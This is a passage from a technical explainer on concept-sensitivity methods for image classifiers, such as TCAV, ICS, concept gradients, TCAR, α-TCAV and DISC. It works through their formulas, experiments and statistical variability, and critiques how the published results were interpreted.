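This helps with the saturated zebra. If the baseline has *s* = 0 and the picture has *s* = 8, the sensitivity is 1 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.625, and multiplying it by 8 gives 5, the stripes' exact contribution to the logit.

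One choice of baseline makes the integral unnecessary. If we subtract a fixed amount λ of the concept from the picture's own activations, the path runs along the concept direction and the formula shrinks to

ICS(*x*) = *h*(*f_l(x)*) − *h*(*f_l(x)* − λ*v*).

This formula reverses RCAV's step, removing some of the concept instead of adding more. The two methods can give results with opposite signs. For picture B, removing one unit of the concept raises the logit from 3 to 4.04, so this formula, applied to the logit, gives −1.04. Adding one unit also raises the logit, by 0.24. The logit can rise in both directions because it is curved, so there is no single answer to whether the concept helps for this picture.

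Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on pictures of red or green bars, with a network trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. Changing a bar's colour changed the network's output by only 0.001 on average. Even so, a linear classifier could identify the colour perfectly from all three layers, and TCAV found colour significant in two of them. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV ignored this difference because it counts only their signs. With ICS, colour scored near zero, while orientation scored about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

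Schrouff and colleagues ran a harder test with photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. For each concept, they compared its score in the network whose task depended on it with its highest score for any class in the other network. The ideal difference for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. But in the last layer of a ResNet-50, the 95% interval for TCAV ran from 0 to 1 for four of the six concepts. For ICS, where a larger difference is better, the six medians were between 0.73 and 0.92, with narrow intervals.

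Those figures depend heavily on the baseline, which was made by subtracting a large amount of the concept. With a black image as the baseline, the differences in the same layer fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. With a baseline that left the network as uncertain as possible, they were 0.06 or less. A small λ also makes every concept look irrelevant, while a very large one can make every direction look relevant. An ICS of 0.2 therefore means little on its own, and scores are comparable only between concepts measured with the same baseline.

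For the class "basketball" in an EfficientNet-B3, TCAV gave the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey the maximum score of 1, gender 0.85 and race 0.91. ICS ranked the ball first, the hoop second, and the floor and the jersey lower. Its scores for gender and race looked the same as those for directions learned from shuffled labels, but Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network is free of bias.

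### Concepts that don't follow a straight line

RCAV and ICS both account for nonlinearity in the layers after the chosen one, but they still represent the concept as one fixed direction, which may be a poor fit. On the clothing pictures, RCAV worked in only two of the layers tested. Pfau and colleagues traced this to the texture changes, which didn't move the activations of different pictures in a consistent direction.

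Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the direction with a function *g* that predicts how strongly a concept is present. They usually obtain it by taking a copy of the classifier and training some of its layers to predict the concept. If *f* is the classifier's output, the concept gradient at activations *x* is

CG(*x*) = ∇*g(x)* · ∇*f(x)* / ‖∇*g(x)*‖².

The formula comes from raising *g* by a tiny amount δ while changing the activations as little as possible. The shortest step that does this is δ∇*g* / ‖∇*g*‖². The dot product of that step with ∇*f* gives the change in the output, and dividing by δ gives the formula. The result is how much the output changes per unit of the concept, rather than per unit of distance in activation space.

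If *g* is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the method gives directional sensitivity on a different scale. With *g* = 3*a* + 4*b*, for example, the direction is again (0.6, 0.8), and picture A's sensitivity of 2.0 becomes a concept gradient of 0.4. This rescaling never changes a sign, so the TCAV score stays the same. If *g* is curved, the direction varies from picture to picture.

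Bai and colleagues first tried an artificial problem in which the concepts were sine functions of the inputs, so they could calculate the right answer exactly. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and at least 0.035 for ordinary concept directions. Part of that gap may come from a mismatch in units, since the right answer was a rate per unit of concept and directional sensitivity isn't measured that way.

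They also used photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 attributes, such as eye colour and bill shape. For each photograph, they checked how many of its labelled attributes were among the 30 highest-scoring concepts. On Inception-v3, 98% were with concept gradients and 73% with TCAV. On ResNet-50, the figures were 98% and 61%. The paper's introduction gives a gap of only 6% between the best results, which doesn't match these numbers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

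The bigger problem with this test is that its labels record which attributes a bird has, and a network may not use many of them. A method that only detected attributes would do well even if its scores were unrelated to the network's decision. The concept gradient is also still a derivative at one point, so saturation remains a problem.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) abandon concept directions in *Concept Activation Regions*. They imagine a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer needs flat boundaries between the species, but the striped animals need not all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the four species form clusters at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, no straight line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones.

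Their method asks which examples a picture's activations lie close to. A kernel κ is a function that gives a high value to two nearby points and a low value to distant ones. With *n* examples *cᵢ* that have the concept and *n* examples *dᵢ* that lack it, all written as activations, the concept density at a point *z* is

ρ(*z*) = (1/*n*) Σ κ(*z*, *cᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ κ(*z*, *dᵢ*).

The density is positive where examples of the concept are more concentrated. Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector machine with the same kind of kernel to draw the region's boundary efficiently. Their class score, TCAR, is the share of the class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region.

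"Concept Activation Regions" compares TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class's examples that human labelers marked as having the concept. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. This is true of the association in the data, but TCAR never uses the logit or its gradient, so its score for wing colour would be the same even if the last layer ignored wing colour completely. TCAR measures whether a layer encodes the concept and how common the concept is within a class, whereas the TCAV score measures how the output responds to the concept. The two scores need not agree, so the low correlations for TCAV aren't evidence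 that it measures sensitivity badly. TCAR's more accurate description of the concept could still be useful for measuring sensitivity. With a smooth kernel, the density has a gradient at every point, so the density could replace *g* in Bai and colleagues' formula.

### One picture or a whole class

For a single picture, a difference in probability is the easiest result to interpret, and both RCAV and the concept-removing form of ICS provide one. They are less prone to errors from saturation than directional sensitivity is, if the step is long enough to leave the region where the output is flat. Concept gradients also apply to single pictures, and are most suitable when there are enough labels to train a good concept function and the output hasn't levelled off.

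For a whole class, the mean ICS is more informative than the TCAV score, because a tiny but consistent effect can produce the maximum TCAV score but not the maximum mean ICS. The TCAV score or RCAV's class score is still worth reporting alongside it to show whether the effect has the same direction across pictures. TCAR instead measures how often a class's pictures show the concept.

Class-level scores may not help much with individual predictions. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether an Inception network would classify each of 40 pictures as a zebra. People with no explanation were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only class-level ICS scores and 82% for those who also saw the scores for each picture. Many of the pictures were unusual cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, which probably made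 the class-level scores less useful.

The gain was smallest on the 11 pictures that the network misclassified, where an explanation would be most valuable. Accuracy on these rose only from 68% to 74%, which could be due to chance. Participants wondered whether the chosen concepts covered everything that mattered, and whether scores near zero meant that the network would not label a picture "zebra".

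## How much the scores vary by chance

Even two random sets of photographs produce a concept direction, and a class such as "zebra" will get a TCAV score for it. A reader can't tell from the score that the concept is meaningless.

Real concepts have a milder version of this problem, because each new draw of comparison pictures changes the direction. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) warns that the same network and concept may give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept tends to raise the class logit, while 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

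### Kim and colleagues' significance test

Kim and colleagues recognised this risk and proposed a test. They learn the direction many times, typically 500, with a different random comparison set each time, and compute a TCAV score for each. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has nothing to do with the class. With *s* runs, an average score *T̄* and a standard deviation *d*, the test statistic is

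*t* = (*T̄* − 0.5) / (*d* / √*s*).

They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divide by two, so a threshold of 5% becomes 2.5%.

This test removed the high "dotted" score for zebras. In the results that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important texture. If Kim and colleagues used the usual 500 runs here, the scores for "dotted" must have averaged between about 0.45 and 0.55, because any average further from 0.5 would have been significant. A high score for "dotted" would then have been due to chance.

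With so many runs, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, *t* is about 4.5, well above the roughly 2.2 needed for significance. Dividing the significance threshold by two is also a weak correction when someone tests many concepts. Testing five concepts in ten layers takes 50 tests, which would give about one false positive on average even if none of the concepts mattered.

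A more serious problem is that the concept pictures stay the same in every run, so any chance peculiarity in them affects all 500 directions. Suppose the "concept" is 30 random photographs, and each run compares them with 30 new ones using the difference of means. In a late layer where every picture has the same gradient, each run's score is 1 if the concept set has the higher average along that gradient and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the concept set's average is one standard error above the average for all photographs, as often happens. A new comparison set will then have a lower average 84% of the time, so the scores will average about 0.84, and the t-test will give a very small p-value even though the concept is meaningless. In this simple case, about 90% of random concept sets would pass the test.

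This may help explain why TCAV's original test gave so many false alarms in Pfau and colleagues' shark experiments, even when they used their own measure of sensitivity.

A better baseline varies the concept set too. A researcher can learn many meaningless directions, either from random pictures or, as Schrouff and colleagues did, from the real pictures with shuffled labels, and compute a score for each. The concept passes only if its score lies outside the range where most of these scores fall. In the late-layer example, about half of the meaningless directions would score 0 and half 1, so a score of 1 for a real concept would not be unusual.

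### More pictures steady the direction but not always the score

Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly the chance variation shrinks as the number of random comparison pictures, *N*, grows. They keep the concept pictures fixed, because labelled examples are expensive while random photographs are almost free. For directions learned by logistic regression, they prove that

√*N* (*w_N* − *w_∞*) → Normal(0, *Σ*).

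Here *w_N* is the weight vector learned with *N* random pictures, before scaling to length one, and *w_∞* is the vector it approaches as *N* grows. The formula means that, for large *N*, the difference between them is approximately normally distributed noise with covariance *Σ*/*N*. The proof assumes, among other things, that *w_∞* exists, that the random pictures' activations lie on all sides of the concept pictures' average, and that extreme activations are rare.

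To measure how much a direction varies, Wenkmann and Garreau add up the variances of its coordinates. This total falls in proportion to 1/*N*, so ten times as many random pictures give a tenth of the variance. They prove similar results for support vector machines and the difference of means. For a given picture, directional sensitivity is the dot product of the direction with a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/*N*.

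More random pictures can't remove the variation that comes from the choice of concept pictures. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random samples. For the difference of means, the total variance of the direction is then

*V_C*/*n_C* + *V_N*/*n_N*,

where *V_C* and *V_N* measure how widely the activations spread within the concept and comparison sets, and *n_C* and *n_N* are the numbers of pictures. Suppose both sets are equally spread and contain 60 pictures each. Increasing the random set to 6,000 only halves the variance, because the part due to the 60 concept pictures stays the same.

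In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, although they had expected it to keep falling along with the variance of the direction. They attribute this to pictures whose sensitivity is at or near zero. The TCAV score counts only signs, and small changes in the direction keep switching the sign for these pictures.

Suppose 80 of the 100 pictures in a class have a clearly positive sensitivity, and the other 20 have an underlying sensitivity of exactly zero, so chance decides their signs. If those 20 signs were independent, the score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02. But they all depend on the same concept direction. If the pictures have similar gradients, their signs change together, and the score jumps between 0.8 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding random pictures brings the 20 sensitivities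 closer to zero but doesn't make their signs more predictable.

Few real pictures have a sensitivity of exactly zero, so the sign of most pictures' sensitivity would eventually settle if enough random pictures were used. But the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the sensitivity, so a picture that is ten times less sensitive needs a hundred times as many.

### The pattern in four kinds of data

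Wenkmann and Garreau tested these predictions on models that take images, tables, text, or images combined with text. In each experiment, they varied *N* from 10 to 300 and learned 50 directions at each value. They drew the random examples from pools of 1,000 for images and up to 50,000 for text, and repeated everything ten times.

For images, they used the zebra class and the textures "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", mainly on a ResNet-50. GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and a vision transformer gave comparable results. For tables, they trained a small network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as the concepts. For text, they used sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts in two language models, one of them a classifier of film reviews. For models that combine images and text, they used CLIP, which measures how well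 a picture matches a phrase, and LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures. With CLIP, they replaced the class logit with the match between a zebra picture and the phrase "a photo of a zebra".

The variability of the directions fell roughly as 1/*N* for all four kinds of data. The variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most settings. Changing the layer, the optimiser or the regularisation strength changed the amount of variation, but mostly not how fast it fell as *N* grew. A value of *N* that works for one network may therefore be too small for another.

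### Averaging several runs

If one TCAV score is unreliable, a user can average several. With *s* independent runs, the variance of the average is the variance of a single score divided by *s*. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by dividing a fixed set of 2,000 random images into more and more subsets and computing a direction and a score from each. The average varied less as the number of subsets grew, even though each subset was smaller.

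For a stable direction, for example to edit a model's activations, they therefore recommend learning it by the difference of means from as many random pictures as the budget allows. This method gave the least variability for a given computing time in their comparison on the census data. For a stable TCAV score, they instead recommend dividing the pictures among several runs of modest size and averaging the results. In their experiments, doubling the number of runs made the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

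Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the pictures makes each direction noisier. To study the cost, they consider a single picture and model its directional sensitivity as a normal variable with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²/*N*. The mean is the underlying sensitivity, and the variance comes from the random choice of examples. (*N* now counts all the pictures used to learn the direction, including the concept pictures.) The ratio √*N* *μ*/*σ* is the signal-to-noise ratio. A single TCAV vote, which is 1 for a positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise, has the mean

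*p* = Φ(√*N* *μ*/*σ*)

and the variance *p*(1 − *p*). Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.4, so the concept raises the logit, but by less than the typical error. The vote is then positive with probability Φ(0.4), or 0.66, and its variance is 0.66 × 0.34, about 0.23. If we split the same pictures into five batches, each batch has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4/√5, or 0.18, and its vote is positive with probability 0.57. The average of the five votes has a mean of 0.57 and a variance of about 0.05.

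The average is much steadier, but it has moved closer to 0.5. Someone comparing concepts could conclude that this one's effects are less consistent than they are, only because of how the pictures were divided.

### Replacing votes with smooth scores

In May 2026, Schnoor and colleagues proposed an alternative called α-TCAV, which learns one direction from all the pictures and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. For a class with *K* pictures, the score is

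TCAV_α = (1/*K*) Σ Φ(α*S(x)*),

where *S(x)* is the directional sensitivity for picture *x*. A sensitivity of zero counts as 0.5, and strongly positive or negative ones count as nearly 1 or 0. The constant α controls how steep the change is between them. As α grows, the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score.

They recommend two settings. To reproduce the mean that a user would get by averaging *s* batches, the value is

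α* = √*N* / (*σ*√(*s* − 1)).

To make each vote a probability, it is

α† = √*N* / *σ*.

If we considered every possible value of the underlying sensitivity equally plausible beforehand, then with α† a picture's vote is the probability that its underlying sensitivity is positive, given the sensitivity observed. The average vote over a class then estimates the share of its pictures whose sensitivity would be positive with unlimited examples.

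The table compares the methods at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.4, using the same normal model. The underlying sensitivity is positive, so the correct vote is 1. The last column gives the average squared distance from 1.

| Method | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single TCAV vote | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Average of five batches | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| α-TCAV with α*, for *s* = 5 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
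| α-TCAV with α† | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

With evidence this weak, even the best method is barely better than always answering 0.5. The choice of method matters more when the evidence is clearer. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the mean squared error is about 0.02 for both a single vote and α†, but 0.06 for the average of five batches.

The setting α* matches the mean of the five batches with about a third less variance. An earlier version of the paper gave the reduction as about half, based on an approximation that understates the variance of the smooth score.

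Either setting requires an estimate of *σ*, which describes how much one picture's sensitivity varies when someone learns the direction again from new examples. The earlier version estimated it from a single direction, by measuring how much the sensitivity differs between pictures of the class. But sensitivity can differ between pictures however precisely we know the direction, because the classifier may rely on stripes far more for one zebra than for another. With this estimate, √*N* also cancels out of the formula for α†, so adding examples doesn't make the votes more decisive, and the result is no longer a calibrated probability. Learning the direction several times from different samples would give a more suitable estimate, but it would take up some of the computing time that α-TCAV is meant to save.

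The earlier version also includes an experiment with a ResNet-50 and the textures "dotted", "striped" and "zigzagged", using 1,000 random pictures, 50 repetitions and a logistic curve in place of Φ. Schnoor and colleagues first divided the sensitivities by their root mean square so that α would have a similar effect in every layer. With α = 1, the variance was only 8% to 13% of that from averaging separate runs, but the scores moved towards 0.5. With α = 3, the scores stayed close to the multi-run average and the variance fell less. The setting α† gave more decisive scores than averaging, but with higher variance. One α-TCAV estimate took about 2 seconds, while averaging 50 runs took 11 seconds.

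In another part of the experiment, the variance of the smooth scores fell as the total number of pictures grew, while that of the ordinary TCAV score stayed flat. This comparison was uneven because the ordinary score always used directions learned from only 50 pictures, so there was no reason to expect its variance to fall. Wenkmann and Garreau did increase the number of pictures behind each direction, so their results are better evidence that the ordinary score's variance levels off.

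Smooth votes also don't make the score a measure of how much a concept matters. The four pictures from earlier, with sensitivities of 2.0, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, have a root mean square of 1.2. After we divide by it and set α = 1, the votes are 0.95, 0.37, 0.84 and 0.63, which average 0.70. The concept with a sensitivity of only 0.01 for every picture has a root mean square of 0.01, so each of its votes is Φ(1), and its score of 0.84 still ranks it above the first concept, though it is far weaker.

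When pictures are limited, a sensible compromise is to estimate the chance variation from several smaller batches, then learn the final direction from all the pictures. A single smooth score can look stable just because α is small, so the spread between batches is worth reporting too.

### A stable score can be wrong

All these methods address the variation that comes from drawing a limited number of examples, but they can't correct an error that every draw shares. If nearly all the example pictures of beds also show curtains, a larger sample from the same source will only make the estimate of the mixture of beds and curtains more precise, and the score may still pass every significance test.

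Neither a larger sample nor a significance test can determine which comparison represents the attribute. In the bird experiment by Schnoor and colleagues, more photographs would reduce the random error in both the overall and within-species results, but the two would still differ if the mix of species causes the gap between them.

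## Concept sensitivity added up over training

DISC sensitivity describes a network that is still learning, whereas TCAV and the methods that followed it describe one whose weights are fixed. Wu and colleagues use it to find spurious correlations, which they observe vary in strength across a training set. For example, cats have much the same shape in every photograph, but only some cats lie on beds, and beds go together with the label "cat" more closely in some parts of the training set than in others. If we split the pictures into subsets and work out what the network would learn from each one, the result for "bed" should vary more than the result for the shape of a cat.

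DISC measures concept sensitivity once per epoch. It divides the training pictures into subsets called environments, computes how each environment would change the last layer's weights, and measures how far that change points along each concept direction. A concept's DISC sensitivity is the variance of these measurements across the environments. DISC then mixes pictures of the concepts with high variance into training images of other classes, to weaken the link between concept and class.

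### Sorting the training pictures into environments

Most training sets have no labels for things like beds, so DISC has to find useful subsets without them. Wu and colleagues first train a network in the ordinary way and run every training picture through it. They use the network's activations and predictions to sort the pictures of each class into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points. Because they include the predictions, pictures on which the network makes similar errors tend to share a cluster. In their released instructions for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, they train the ordinary network and the DISC network for 100 epochs each.

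Each environment combines one cluster from every class, so three clusters of cats and three of dogs make three environments. We would learn little from an environment that contained only cats, because the network could lower its loss there by always predicting "cat". The choice among the six possible pairings is arbitrary, so DISC keeps the same clusters but pairs them again at random in every epoch.

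The measurement depends on how well the clusters separate the spurious property. If every cluster of cats had the same share of beds, "bed" would have a similar influence in every environment and would look stable. The MetaShift training set has 380 cats with beds, 231 cats with sofas, 367 dogs with bikes and 145 dogs with benches. Wu and colleagues used two clusters per class, which matched these four groups well. On Waterbirds, they used three clusters per class, which only partly captured the backgrounds. They point out that good environments are hard to find when the groups are as unequal as they are in Waterbirds.

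They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when pictures lie close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. About three clusters per class usually worked best. They suspect that with many more clusters, the sensitivity would become arbitrary and pick up unimportant concepts.

### What each environment would change

Let *a* be the activations that enter the last layer for one picture. The logit for class *y* is

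*z_y* = *w_y · a* + *b_y*,

where *w_y* holds the weights for that class and *b_y* is a constant. Let *p_y* be the probability that the network gives to class *y*, and let *t_y* be 1 if *y* is the correct label and 0 otherwise. In this notation, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

*L* = −*z_label* + log Σ exp(*z_c*),

with the sum running over all classes *c*. Its derivative with respect to one logit is *p_y* − *t_y*. Each weight in *w_y* affects the logit in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so the gradient for the whole list of weights is

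∂*L*/∂*w_y* = (*p_y* − *t_y*) *a*.

Training moves the weights against the gradient, in the direction (*t_y* − *p_y*)*a*. To find how far this points along a concept direction *v*, we take the dot product:

(*t_y* − *p_y*)(*a · v*).

The first factor is the network's error on the picture, and the second is the picture's position along the concept direction. Wu and colleagues call the average of this quantity over an environment the concept tendency score. A positive score for "cat" and "bed" means training on that environment alone would make the "cat" logit depend more positively on "bed". To save time, they estimate the score from a small random batch of each environment.

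The table gives an invented example with three environments, each containing one cat and one dog. A picture has position 2 along the direction for "bed" if it shows a bed and position 1 if it doesn't.

| Environment | Picture | Probability of "cat" | Position | Contribution | Tendency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat on a bed | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | |
| 1 | Dog on grass | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 × 1 = −0.2 | 0.30 |
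| 2 | Cat on grass | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | |
| 2 | Dog on grass | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 × 1 = −0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Cat on grass | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | |
| 3 | Dog on a bed | 0.3 | 2 | −0.3 × 2 = −0.6 | −0.10 |

The tendency scores are 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10, with a mean of 0.10. They differ from the mean by 0.20, 0 and −0.20, so the variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.027. This is the DISC sensitivity of "bed" in the example. (Some software divides by 2 instead of 3 here, which gives 0.04. That would change all the concepts' values by the same factor.)

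### Which class a concept belongs to

DISC also assigns each concept to a class, which determines which images it mixes the concept pictures into. It adds up the tendency scores over the environments and picks the class with the largest total. In the example, the total is 0.30 for "cat" and −0.30 for "dog". The totals are opposite because the two probabilities add up to one, so an error in one is the opposite error in the other. DISC therefore correctly assigns "bed" to "cat".

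But the formula in the main text uses the gradient without the minus sign. Taken literally, it gives −0.30 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", so "bed" would belong to "dog". DISC would then mix pictures of beds into the cat images and strengthen the correlation it is meant to weaken.

In the appendix, Wu and colleagues use the opposite sign. They analyse a simpler model with squared loss and write the same quantity as *X*ᵀ(*y* − *Xβ*)/*B*, which is the negative gradient. Here *X* holds the concept values of *B* pictures, *y* their labels and *β* the weights. This sign also fits their results, which tie "bed" to cats and "bamboo" to landbirds, so they very probably intended it. In their conference slides, they multiply the gradient by a factor λ but don't give its value, so the slides don't show which sign they used.

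With two classes, the sign affects only which class a concept belongs to, because negating a set of numbers doesn't change its variance. With more classes, the wrong sign can select a class whose tendency scores have a different variance. Of the paper's four main image sets, this could matter only for FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 classes.

### What a variance leaves out

If the tendency scores for "bed" were 0.20 in all three environments, their variance would be zero and "bed" would have the lowest possible sensitivity, even though the average tendency towards "bed" would be twice as strong as in the example. DISC sensitivity therefore measures how much a concept's influence varies between environments, so it can miss a shortcut that works equally well in all of them.

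Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat in the training set lay on a bed, no one could tell from the data whether cats or beds define the class. They exclude such cases from their mathematical analysis by assuming that the presence of each spurious concept varies across environments by more than a fixed amount. They also assume that no spurious concept occurs in more than one class, and that the concepts that define the classes are numerous and individually weak. Under these assumptions, the spurious concepts have much higher sensitivities than the defining ones.

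An unstable influence needn't be spurious, either. A bird's feet help identify it, but they are usually out of sight when it swims. If one cluster contained mostly swimming birds, "feet" would probably have a different tendency score there than elsewhere.

The formula can also produce a variance that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose every picture in the table had position 2 on some direction, so the direction couldn't tell them apart. Its tendency scores would still be 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, because the network's errors balance out differently in the third environment. The variance would be about 0.002 instead of zero.

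This could easily happen in practice. The concept pictures come from an image generator, so photographs of skin, for example, may all lie well to one side along many of the directions. Subtracting the average activations of the training pictures before computing the scores would remove this shared offset. The last layer's constants could compensate for the shift, so the predictions would not have to change.

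Wu and colleagues also don't specify whether they scale the concept directions to length one. If they don't, a direction twice as long gets a sensitivity four times as high. A support vector machine's weight vector is generally longer when the two sets of pictures are harder to separate, so concepts that are harder to separate would tend to get higher values.

### The test on skin lesions

The cumulative concept sensitivity is the sum of a concept's DISC sensitivities over the epochs of training:

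*C* = *S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S_E*,

where *S_e* is the sensitivity in epoch *e* and *E* is the number of epochs. Wu and colleagues use it to rank concepts by how strongly they are involved in spurious correlations over the whole of training.

Wu and colleagues tested this ranking on ISIC, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. The classifier has to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from benign lesions. The photographs may contain seven artefacts that don't define either class: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. They used several training sets that Bissoto, Valle and Avila built in 2020. Each training set strengthens different correlations between these artefacts and the diagnosis, and the matching test set reverses them.

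For ISIC, they used only the 5 colours and 53 textures in the concept bank. The three concepts with the highest cumulative sensitivity were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained". They measured the association between each artefact and the diagnosis with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For example, if half the lesions were melanomas, and rulers appeared next to 70% of the melanomas and 30% of the benign lesions, Cramér's V would be 0.4. They report that gel bubbles, rulers and ink were among the artefacts most strongly associated with the diagnosis.

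| Concept | Cumulative sensitivity | Similar artefact | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.056 | Gel bubbles | 0.184 |
| Stripes | 0.032 | Ruler | 0.411 |
| Stained | 0.030 | Ink | 0.215 |

Wu and colleagues call the alignment between the concepts and the artefacts strong, and conclude that DISC's interpretations are trustworthy. The concept names do fit the artefacts quite well, since a ruler has a row of parallel marks and ink can look like a stain.

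However, the order of the sensitivities does not match the order of the associations. "Dotted" has by far the highest sensitivity, but gel bubbles have the weakest association of the three. Rulers have the strongest association, but the sensitivity of "stripes" is little more than half that of "dotted". The two orders agree only in placing "stripes" (rulers) above "stained" (ink), and those two sensitivities differ by just 0.002.

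This doesn't prove that the sensitivities are wrong, because the two columns measure different things. Cramér's V describes the data as a whole and doesn't depend on any network. DISC sensitivity depends on how the network's errors differ between environments. If rulers were linked to the diagnosis to the same degree in every cluster, they could have a high Cramér's V and a low sensitivity. For the same reason, the numbers can't confirm the sensitivities either, and the test depends on the similarity of the names.

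That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone had to judge which names matched after the results were known. Wu and colleagues compare the two sets of names in an illustration, but their text explains only the match between rulers and stripes. With 58 concepts and seven artefacts, many other results could also have been matched convincingly. For example, "veined" or "fibrous" could have been matched to hair, "blackness" to dark corners and "smeared" to ink.

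The bank also contained "bubbly", which seems a better match for gel bubbles than "dotted", and "lined", which describes a ruler at least as well as "stripes", but neither reached the top three. Wu and colleagues present the result as a sign that DISC can find a substitute when the bank has no "ruler". That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the closest substitutes ranked lower. Lesions can also look dotted or stained, so those two concepts may partly reflect features of the skin that a doctor would want the classifier to use.

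A stricter test would fix the pairs before training and compare the rankings for all seven artefacts. Learning a direction for each artefact from labelled skin photographs would also remove the need to judge whether "dotted" means gel bubbles.

Wu and colleagues also don't state whether the sums come from ordinary training or from DISC. They present the sums as a check on DISC's interpretations, so a DISC run seems more likely. In that case, DISC was changing the network while measuring it. A high sensitivity for "dotted" in one epoch led DISC to mix in more dotted pictures, which should have lowered the sensitivity in later epochs. A low total could then mean either that the network had little tendency to use a concept or that DISC corrected that tendency quickly. The paper also gives only one total per concept, although ISIC has several training sets with different correlations and Wu and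 colleagues ran every experiment three times.

On Waterbirds, DISC's results were similar to those of an earlier method by Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, which explains mistakes by finding the changes in concepts that would correct them. Wu and colleagues note that this is expected, since both methods use concept directions. The two methods could therefore share any errors in those directions.

### Removing concepts from the bank

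No concept bank can contain every possible shortcut, so Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the right concept is missing. On MetaShift, they removed "sofa" and "bed", which appear with cats in the training data. On Waterbirds, they removed "bamboo" and "forest", which appear with landbirds. Then they ran DISC again and compared the top three concepts.

| Image set and class | Top three before | Top three after |
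|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, cat | Wrinkle, bed, curtain | Fireplace, bedrooms, paisley |
| Waterbirds, landbird | Bamboo, forests, flowerpot | Canopy, ground, plant |

The new concepts still suggest the right kind of place, a room in a house for the cats and vegetation for the landbirds. Someone who saw only the second list for Waterbirds would probably suspect the background. Removing the concepts also did little harm to DISC as a training method. Worst-group accuracy fell by 0.2% on MetaShift and 0.9% on Waterbirds. Wu and colleagues explain that a forest and a canopy share attributes such as leaves and greenness, so their concept directions are similar and one can replace the other.

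All three concepts changed in both lists, which the paper doesn't discuss. "Wrinkle", "curtain" and "flowerpot" were still in the bank. If removing "bed" had no other effect, "wrinkle" and "curtain" should have moved up to first and second place, and only one new concept should have appeared.

The top three may have changed for several reasons. The comparison pictures for each concept come from the rest of the bank, so removing two concepts slightly changes all the other directions. Without pictures of beds, DISC also mixes different pictures into the training images, which changes the network. The rest of the change may be chance, since the batches and the pairing of clusters are random. Repeating the run with the full bank would show how much the top three vary by chance. If they often change this much, the individual names mean little, though the general theme may still be reliable.

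### The curves for ordinary training and DISC

Wu and colleagues also tracked the sensitivity from epoch to epoch. On ISIC, the top three concepts started DISC training with fairly high sensitivities, which they attribute to networks with random initial weights tending to learn spurious properties early. The average over the three concepts then fell almost to zero. With ordinary training, the average rose and was still high at the end, and the network did worse on the test images. They report the same pattern for their other image sets. On Waterbirds, the sensitivities of the spurious concepts for landbirds were lower at the end of DISC training than at the start.

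They conclude that DISC brought the weights to a "sweet spot" where spurious concepts don't affect the network. The better test results are independent evidence that DISC reduced the network's reliance on the artefacts. The falling curve is less independent, because DISC uses the same quantity that the curve shows to choose which pictures to mix in.

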